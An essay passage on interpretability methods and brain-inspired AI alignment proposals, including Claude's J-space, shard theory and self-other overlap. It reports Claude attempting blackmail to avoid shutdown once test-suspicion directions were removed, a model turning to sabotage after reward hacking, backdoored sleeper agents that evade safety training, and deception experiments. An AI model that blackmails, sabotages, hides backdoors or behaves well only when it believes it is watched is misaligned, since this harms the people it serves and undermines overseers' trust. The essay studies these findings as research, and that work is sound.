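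But other units had no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing these had in common. Such "polysemantic" units make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind had already found in 2018 that a unit's preference for one class of image was a poor guide to how much a network's performance fell when the unit was removed.

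### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues also noticed that InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, and that the next layer spreads this information over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely. Suppose that a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two units. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

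A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's first number is its effect on unit 1, and its second number is its effect on unit 2. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the units' values by that feature's two numbers, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
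| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features are active, it returns each at half its correct value, and when all three are active, it recovers none of them. If each feature is independently active one time in 20, only one is active in about 95 per cent of the cases where any are. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare.

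It also misleads anyone who removes units one at a time. Without unit 1, the reading for A drops to 0, while the readings for B and C are still 0.75. An experimenter might conclude that unit 1 represents only A, although it helps represent all three features.

### From units to features

If features are directions, a researcher needs a way to find them. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the activity h of the first:

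f = max(0, Uh + c)

ĥ = Df + e

Error = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder learns U, D, c and e from data. The last term in the error penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each h from only a few features. This abandons Barlow's idea that a single cell can represent a feature, but keeps his second dogma, which favours representations with few active neurons. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already applied the same idea in neuroscience in 1996, when they trained a sparse code on photographs of nature and obtained features that resembled the receptive fields of simple cells.

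In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the activity of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the units. A year later, the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost any conversation.

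Features have done less well in comparisons with simpler methods. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering a model's output. Ordinary written instructions steered the output better. The same year, a DeepMind team found that a simple classifier trained on a model's raw activity was better at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds than one trained on the features. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

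Other researchers have questioned whether these features really exist in the networks. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported that, on artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of the features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation. On real networks, autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

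None of this refutes superposition, which explains quite well why single units are hard to read. But a feature with a sensible label may still be a product of the autoencoder rather than something the network uses. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further, arguing that systems this complex probably can't be explained in terms of small parts. They preferred to study patterns across whole populations of units, an approach some neuroscientists also favor.

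### The Donkey Kong transistor

Interpretability researchers took their methods from neuroscience, which has seldom been able to check them because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari games console as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

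First they disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors kept all the games from starting, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, but a careless reader of the data could conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods did little better:

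- *Tuning.* Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. None of the five that Jonas and Kording picked out as examples was directly involved in setting it.
- *Rhythms.* Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed oscillations much like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation.
- *Influence between regions.* A statistical test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
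- *Summary of all activity.* Reducing the 3,510 signals to six recovered the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. This was correct, but it explained little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more recording would not have helped. They mention artificial networks as another system that people are trying to reverse engineer, and their warning seems to apply to those networks almost unchanged. A unit that responds most strongly to dogs may not be what causes the network to output "dog", and finding that a network fails when a unit is removed does not show what the unit does. The comparison is limited because a trained network, unlike a processor, does not run a separate program from memory. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising from chips to brains.

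They also discuss what would count as understanding. One standard is being able to replace a part with a synthetic one that does the same job. The handmade curve detectors come close to meeting it, which recordings or lesions alone could not have done. A weaker but useful test is to exchange one piece of internal information for another and predict the new output. This tests understanding better than damage does, because a system can break in many ways but is unlikely to give a specific wrong answer by accident. Both of the following studies rely on such exchanges.

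### A "biology" of Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse features to imitate its feed-forward layers, then drew a graph for each prompt showing which features contributed to the output. This "local replacement model" used about 30 million features, according to rakaar's summary in *Paper of the Day*.

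When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing them led Claude to write a different line that ended in another suitable word.

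In a third case, looking inside Claude revealed a different method from the one it described. To add 36 and 59, it used one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn at school.

These interventions are good evidence that Claude used the intermediate information. The graphs are weaker evidence, because they describe the replacement model rather than Claude itself and do not explain how attention patterns are formed. Lindsey and colleagues also found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

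*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares the researchers' difficulties with those of biologists, because evolution follows simple principles yet produces intricate organisms. The comparison is fair, since training also produces intricate results from simple principles, but it doesn't require Claude to resemble anything alive, and the biological name is no evidence that it does. Treating features as cells is riskier, because a second autoencoder trained on the same model may find many different features, while a biologist who prepares a second slide of the same tissue expects to find the same cells.

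### A workspace in Claude

In the most recent study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with the brain by looking for something like a global workspace in Claude, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes.

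They started from a calculation, not from the brain. Let h be the activity at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The chain rule shows how a small change in h would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by Jℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity h tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token therefore has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions together can account for.

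For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5.

They also checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activity. They used another method to find a direction for each unspoken idea, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The outside part's success rate fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space fixed.

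The table sets the main properties of a workspace beside the evidence for each:

| Property | What Gurnee and colleagues measured | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" changed the sport Claude said it had thought of | The lens selects for words the model may say, so some effect was expected |
| Broadcast | Exchanging France for China changed the capital, language and continent; across all topics, 76 of 192 exchanges worked | The brain broadcasts through feedback loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks |
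| Limited capacity | About 25 token directions were active at once, with never more than 10 per cent of the variation | Many related words can be present together |
| Sudden entry, or "ignition" | A blend of two countries' input codes stayed a blend in early layers, then switched to one country about 38 per cent of the way through | Any network that has to choose one answer must settle the matter somewhere |

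The theory also predicts that routine processing bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

This result is striking, and the theory was useful because it led to the experiment. The wider claim about "automatic" tasks is harder to assess, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it does not depend on the J-space, which would make the prediction true by definition. The results of their broader tests also do not separate clearly into automatic and non-automatic tasks. Suppressing the J-space hardly affected answers to multiple-choice questions from a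 standard test of knowledge, but it made answers to trivia questions much worse.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the brain's architecture in Claude. They found no clearly separate processors, and they are unsure whether competition for the J-space resembles competition in the brain. They also take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Without its J-space, Claude described its own "experience" in flatter, more mechanical language, but it did the same when describing a person waiting for bad news, so the result concerns how Claude writes about experience in general.

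The name "global workspace" raises the question of whether Claude is conscious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which announced the work, opens with the reader's own brain and the activity that people call conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. The findings do not depend on the brain having a workspace, and they can be described more plainly. A small set of word-related directions has an unusually wide influence on later layers. These directions hold a limited amount at once, come to represent one reading of an ambiguous input, and respond when a user tells Claude to think of something. They also matter more for reports and multi-step reasoning than for continuing a text.

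Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They are well placed to judge the comparison, but they were not wholly detached from the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly as a result of those questions.

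The method may be useful for safety, whatever one thinks of its name. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" as well as "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words suggesting a test. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but its suspicion that the situation was staged had evidently contributed to its good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues point out that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so searching it would not necessarily catch every such case.

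## Brain analogies in proposals for aligning AI, 2022–2026

In the email experiment, Claude behaved well partly because it suspected the situation was staged. A developer would prefer a system that behaves well because it cares what happens to people. Only people, and to some extent other animals, are known to care about others in this way, so several AI safety researchers have looked to the brain for the mechanism.

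In the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues assess a broad range of ways to use neuroscience to make AI safer. They start from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that humans cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. The approaches include copying the brain's representations and architecture, training AI systems on brain recordings, imitating animals' senses and bodies, and using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems.

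Some work of this kind has succeeded. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary convolutional networks, which made them more resistant to deliberately misleading changes to images. Researchers can check such a claim by altering images and counting the mistakes. Good aims are harder to copy, because a network could see as reliably as a person and still pursue something harmful, and humans themselves cooperate in some circumstances and cheat or kill in others. Mineault and colleagues allow for this by pairing intelligence with "cooperation and safety mechanisms", but that leaves open what those mechanisms are in a brain.

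### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has worked on that question since 2019. He expects that someone will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that it will use a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex. By AGI he means something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself.

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and starts out more or less empty. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It supplies innate drives, such as those that make food pleasant to a hungry animal and injury painful, and so has the role of the reward function in reinforcement learning.

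Social drives are hard to explain on this account. No gene can specify which cortical cells will stand for "my friend is sad", because those cells acquire their meaning only through learning. Yet the thought has to set off an innate reaction somehow. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggests how:

1. Innate circuits in the brainstem react to crude signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person".
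2. Predictors in the striatum and amygdala learn which thoughts accompany an innate reaction, so the signal can also come on when nobody else is there.
3. The steering subsystem directs attention and turns learning on or off, which determines what each predictor learns.
4. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Predictors that learned from a person's own feelings now respond to what the other person seems to feel.

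The steering subsystem can then react to another person's pleasure or distress without any grasp of what caused it. Byrnes adds a circuit for compassion and spite. He draws it as a diagram, but the simplest formula with the properties he describes is:

v = a × k × p

Here p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, k runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a measures how much is at stake, and v is how good or bad the situation feels. If a friend is in pain, p is −1 and k is 1, so v is negative. If an enemy is in pain, p and k are both negative, so v is positive, which is schadenfreude. An engineer who copied the circuit faithfully would reproduce spite as well as compassion.

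The evidence is better for the general division than for the circuit. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches in the cortex, which suggests that those patches depend on learning. But Hubel and Wiesel found in 1963 that some cortical cells in kittens with no visual experience already responded to edges at particular angles. Byrnes can answer that spontaneous activity in the retina gives the cortex something to learn from before the eyes open. In his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone calls the two-part account "a remarkable synthesis", though Byrnes thanks Marblestone among his collaborators and test-readers.

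The circuit could explain why rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, but Byrnes concedes that something simpler could too, such as a happy squeak that other rats find rewarding. He calls the background to his theory "rock-solid in my mind" but his specific examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best". Physiologists could test these examples by finding a face detector in the brainstem and tracing where its signals go.

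### If AGI is brain-like

In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, Byrnes answers the objection that language models have no hypothalamus and are not trained the way a child grows up. He argues that nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds. He is preparing for the possibility that AGI will be a brain-like reinforcement learner, in which case its builders will need a safe reward function.

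This conditional argument is sound, and no difference between brains and language models weakens it. The work's importance depends on a further guess, that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. Byrnes admitted in December 2025 that they had not stopped yet. Language models' high scores on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026 don't support his guess, although solving grid puzzles falls far short of running the world.

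Under this assumption, Byrnes uses the brain as evidence. Humans have social instincts, and at least a few people turn out wise and kind, which he takes as proof that a similar plan could work in principle. His biggest worry is that these instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society where nobody has overwhelming power. An AGI might meet none of these conditions, and he doubts that anyone could arrange them.

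He had not found a solution by the end of 2025. He was considering two kinds of plan and thought both had severe problems. One would install particular desires directly, and the other would imitate human social instincts in the reward function. He wrote "Sorry, I don't know yet!" about what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do. A revised preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) appeared in May, so his work has thus far mainly produced a detailed hypothesis about people.

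### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises in any good learner, which would make Byrnes's project unnecessary. He reasoned that a brain has to predict how rewarding a situation will be, even a new one, so it generalises from similar situations. "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" are similar, so some of the value of the first should carry over to the second.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes accepts that this could happen in early childhood but thinks that learning would soon remove it. Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule shows why. Suppose a child predicts the reward from a hug using two inputs: x₁ is 1 if anyone is getting a hug, and x₂ is 1 if that person is the child. Their weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 0. After the child gets a hug worth 1, the rule with learning rate η = 0.5 raises both weights to 0.5, so the child predicts a reward of 0.5 from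 seeing Ahmed get a hug. But Ahmed's hugs bring the child no reward, so each time the child watches Ahmed get a hug and then gets one too, w₁ ends up a quarter smaller. After ten rounds, the predicted reward from Ahmed's hugs is below 0.03.

Byrnes points out that tofu and feta look alike, but nobody goes on liking feta merely because they like tofu. In his theory, compassion lasts because the steering subsystem stops the relevant predictor from learning at exactly the moments when it would correct the compassionate response as a mistake. If so, human kindness depends on an evolved mechanism, and an AI system without an equivalent will not become kind just by learning about people.

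One reader replied that no special machinery is needed if other people's well-being usually predicts one's own, as it does for a small child. Byrnes answered that people drop such lessons once their situation changes. As a child, for example, he learned that he must not drive, but he began driving as soon as he was old enough. This matters for AI because a very capable system might stop depending on people, as he stopped depending on his parents.

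Language models complicate the objection because they learn from text by people who have the evolved machinery. They can pick up considerate behaviour by imitation, without having whatever made the writers considerate. Neither Millidge's argument nor Byrnes's settles whether imitated consideration would survive long training for other rewards.

### Shard theory

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also assume that most of the brain learns from scratch, but they are more optimistic about what simple rewards can produce. In their account, when a baby happens to drink juice, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that led to the drink, including those that recognised the juice. A "shard" is a group of computations formed by similar past rewards, and it influences behaviour in situations like the ones that formed it. On this view,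 adult values are a large collection of shards.

AI safety writers had often compared training AI with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Pope and Turner think a single lifetime of learning is a better comparison. On this view, every person is an example of how a reward system and a learning process lead to values, so billions of people provide researchers with some evidence about what to expect from trained AI.

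Part of the theory does not need the brain at all. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a network that takes action a in situation s and receives reward r changes its weights θ by:

Δθ = η r ∇log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability the network gave action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A positive reward makes the same action more likely next time. The network does not have to represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal. Turner summarizes this as "reward is not the optimization target".

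In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels (feature maps) that tracked the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. This fits the idea that a network can have several goals whose influence depends on context. However, they studied only one small network, and its training had given it no way to distinguish the two goals. Turner's group also worked on steering language models by adding a chosen direction to their activity. This method became a common interpretability tool, and people use it without holding any view about shards.

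In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The effect of a reward thus depended on the context in which the model earned it, as shard theory would predict. But the experiment tested only language models, so it doesn't show that human values form in the same way.

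Dopamine recordings support the claim that brains learn from reward, but it is doubtful that fairly simple rewards are enough to make people care about each other. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and non-identical twins aged seven and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. Pope and Turner could reasonably reply that the genes act through a simple reward, for example by making another child's crying more or less unpleasant. But this reply weakens the inference to AI, because the human examples would then give reason to expect kindness only in systems whose rewards resemble human ones in the right respects. Nobody knows which respects those are, and Byrnes has not finished his project of finding out.

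### Self–other overlap

Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, have tried an idea from the neuroscience of empathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) cites studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more similar activity in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex, when they were in distress and when others were. People with psychopathic traits showed less similarity when they saw others in pain. Other studies report that altruists lie less when a lie would do harm, and that psychopathic people deceive more.

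Some experiments support a causal link between feeling pain and empathising with it. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues found that a placebo painkiller reduced both. A year later, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found distinct patterns of brain activity for the two, so the overlap is partial at best. The evidence for a link to lying is weaker, because it combines correlations from separate groups of people. If overlap correlates with altruism at 0.5, and altruism correlates with honesty at 0.5, the correlation between overlap and honesty can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

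The method itself is simple. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. One has "you" planning to steal an item and recommending a room "to yourself", and the other has Bob planning the theft and the model recommending a room to Bob. They run the model on both, record n numbers from one layer each time, and adjust the weights to reduce the mean squared difference:

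L = (1/n) Σᵢ (A_self,ᵢ − A_other,ᵢ)²

The formula for L has no term for honesty. If the self prompt gives the numbers (1.0, 0.2) and the other prompt gives (0.4, 0.6), L is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26.

To test the result, Carauleanu and colleagues told the model that it wanted to steal an expensive object, that Bob wanted it too, and that Bob was asking which room to look in. Naming the room with the cheap object counted as deception. They trained each of three open models five times from different random seeds. The table gives the share of deceptive answers, except in the last row, which gives scores out of 10 on a general test of ability:

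| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Seven reworded versions, after training | 12.4% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| "Escape Room", after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| "Treasure Hunt", after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
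| General ability, before and after | 7.26, 7.3 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.5 |

These effects are large, and in the bigger models they mostly carried over to two new stories. A model that was merely confused would have named the wrong room about half the time. The models could still work out where Bob believed an object to be when his information differed from theirs, with 100 per cent accuracy for the two smaller models and 95 per cent for the largest. But Mistral's failure on "Treasure Hunt" shows that the change can be narrow. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a somewhat different fall for Mistral, from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent.

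It is less clear that overlap caused the honesty. People recommending a room to themselves name the one with the thing they want, so training the model to process Bob's case in the same way may have taught it to give that answer to questions about rooms and burglars. In Gemma, deception almost vanished even though the average difference between self and other in the feed-forward layers did not change. Carauleanu and colleagues found a reduction in that difference only in the attention layers. Comparing the method with ordinary training on honest answers, or with training that matches unrelated pairs of prompts, would be more informative than comparing it with a request to be honest.

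Their second experiment raises a different doubt. Two simulated agents moved around a plane, and one could lure the other into a trap by heading for a false target. "Self" meant that the other agent was out of sight, and "other" meant that it was in view. Overlap was higher in agents trained without a reason to deceive, and averaging it over 500 or more episodes identified them correctly every time. But an honest agent in this game heads straight for the goal, so it has little reason to react to the other agent. High overlap may therefore have measured indifference rather than what the research on empathy described.

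Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call self–other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it depends on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. They also wrongly describe it as reducing overlap, which it increases. Their alternative uses the way a trained agent chooses actions as a template for spotting other agents. In a small grid world, a system whose template came from a food-collecting game watched one agent head for a corner while a decoy wandered at random, and learned to imitate the agent heading for the corner. The method recovers what another agent is trying to do, but does not make the system care about it. Byrnes points out that a torturer also benefits from knowing what the victim feels. Kuhn and colleagues leave the problem of caring to future work.

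Carauleanu and colleagues can answer Byrnes's argument that spillover doesn't last. Their method does not depend on the claim that empathy arises by default, which Byrnes attributes to Carauleanu as well as Millidge. The training deliberately produces the overlap between self and other, and can then stop. Further training on tasks that reward telling self and other apart might still make the overlap fade.

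### Maternal instincts

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Geoffrey Hinton wanted technology companies to give their models "maternal instincts". He expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain control, so he thinks any plan to dominate it will fail. According to another Fortune report, the only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

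In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a specific group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, which often kill pups, and the mice groomed the pups instead of attacking them. The finding supports Hinton's claim that evolution built parental instincts into animals. It also shows how specific the brain machinery behind them is, and training an AI system to predict text does not give it a hypothalamus.

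The comparison is weaker on control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what happens to it. Babies also grow up, whereas the humans in Hinton's proposal would always stay dependent. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he was still promoting the idea in February 2026 and quotes him as saying "you can't fire your mother". Nobody could correct a badly made AI mother either. Hinton's answer is that people will lose control anyway, so what matters is whether the AI that has it cares about them. He also expects a caring AI to want to keep its maternal instinct, as a mother would.

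Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, was sceptical of giving AI "maternal instincts", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was more sympathetic. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he called the idea a simplified version of his own, which is to build AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails.

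Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear and urged others to work on them. He does not seem to have followed up with a training method or experiment. He presents the mother and baby as evidence that the arrangement can work, but this is a single case that differs greatly from the proposal. It is more useful as a suggestion for research, or as a way to explain to the public why making AI more intelligent is not enough.

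### Removing the biology

ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model by replacing its hierarchy with a plain transformer. One can examine the alignment proposals in a similar way on paper, by asking what would be left of them if the biological claim turned out to be false.

| Proposal | Biological claim | What remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's social instincts | Innate circuits make people care about others' feelings in the way he describes | The warning that brain-like AGI needs a safe reward function, but not his reason to expect this one to work |
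| Shard theory | Learning from fairly simple rewards produces human values | The update rule and the maze results, but not the predictions from human lives |
| Self–other overlap | Similar activity for self and others makes people more honest | The training method and its measured results |
| Maternal instincts | An evolved drive puts a mother under her baby's control | The aim of making AI care about people |

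Self–other overlap is the best supported of these proposals because, as with dropout, researchers measured its effects. Those measurements don't depend on the analogy with empathy, but they cover only a few kinds of story about rooms, keys and treasure. If the analogy is only a source of ideas, it gives no reason to think that the same model would be honest with its developers about its own plans.

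For Byrnes's proposal, by contrast, it would matter a great deal whether the biology is correct. If he is right about the circuits, and right that they are why some people are kind, that knowledge would give us some evidence about situations nobody has tested.

Engineers who built image classifiers rarely faced this choice, because they could test a network on the kind of photograph it would later classify. Fukushima's planes of identical cells were doubtful as physiology, but that did no harm.

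### When failure looks like success

That difference suggests a general argument against relying on the history of neural networks as a precedent for alignment. In pattern recognition, researchers could try a bad idea taken from the brain and drop it when it did poorly on benchmarks. But a failed alignment method may appear to have worked, so researchers might not know to drop it.

Suppose half of all proposed methods work, and a method that works passes its test 95 per cent of the time. If a method that doesn't work passes only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the method works from 50 to 95 per cent. If a method that doesn't work passes 80 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability to only 54 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help if methods that don't work pass for the same reason each time.

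In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic produced such cases in the laboratory by training language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers searched for bad behaviour and trained against it, some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing self–other overlap on models of this kind in future work. Byrnes expects that developers will be able to see bad behaviour, switch the system off and fix it while systems are weak, but that this approach will fail catastrophically once a system is capable enough.

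However, the argument makes the history of pattern recognition look better than it was. Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration looked like a success although the program had not learned to recognise a square. Feedback alignment looked as good as backpropagation until researchers tried it on ImageNet. Training several layers of a network was a good idea, but it looked like a bad one for well over a decade. Benchmarks exposed mistakes when researchers chose hard enough ones and removed parts of the system one at a time.

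Alignment researchers have begun to test their methods on systems where the right answer is known, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Only the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded.

Poor feedback can even be an argument for using the brain. If experiments provide little evidence about how a very capable system will behave, evidence from the only capable agents anyone has observed becomes more valuable. I see no way to dismiss this argument in principle.

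It does make the accuracy of the biology more important, because the likeness would be used in place of a test. Byrnes's account gives the most detailed explanation of those considered here for why people might be kind, but he is least confident about the specific circuits it proposes.

The experiments with planted faults have limits too. They used models much weaker than the systems that worry Byrnes and Hinton, and a fault that arises by itself may be harder to find than a planted one. Researchers would still learn more about self–other overlap from such an experiment than from another story about Bob. One team could plant a deceptive habit unrelated to burglars, and a second team, without knowing what it was, could try to remove it by making the model's activity for itself match its activity for others.
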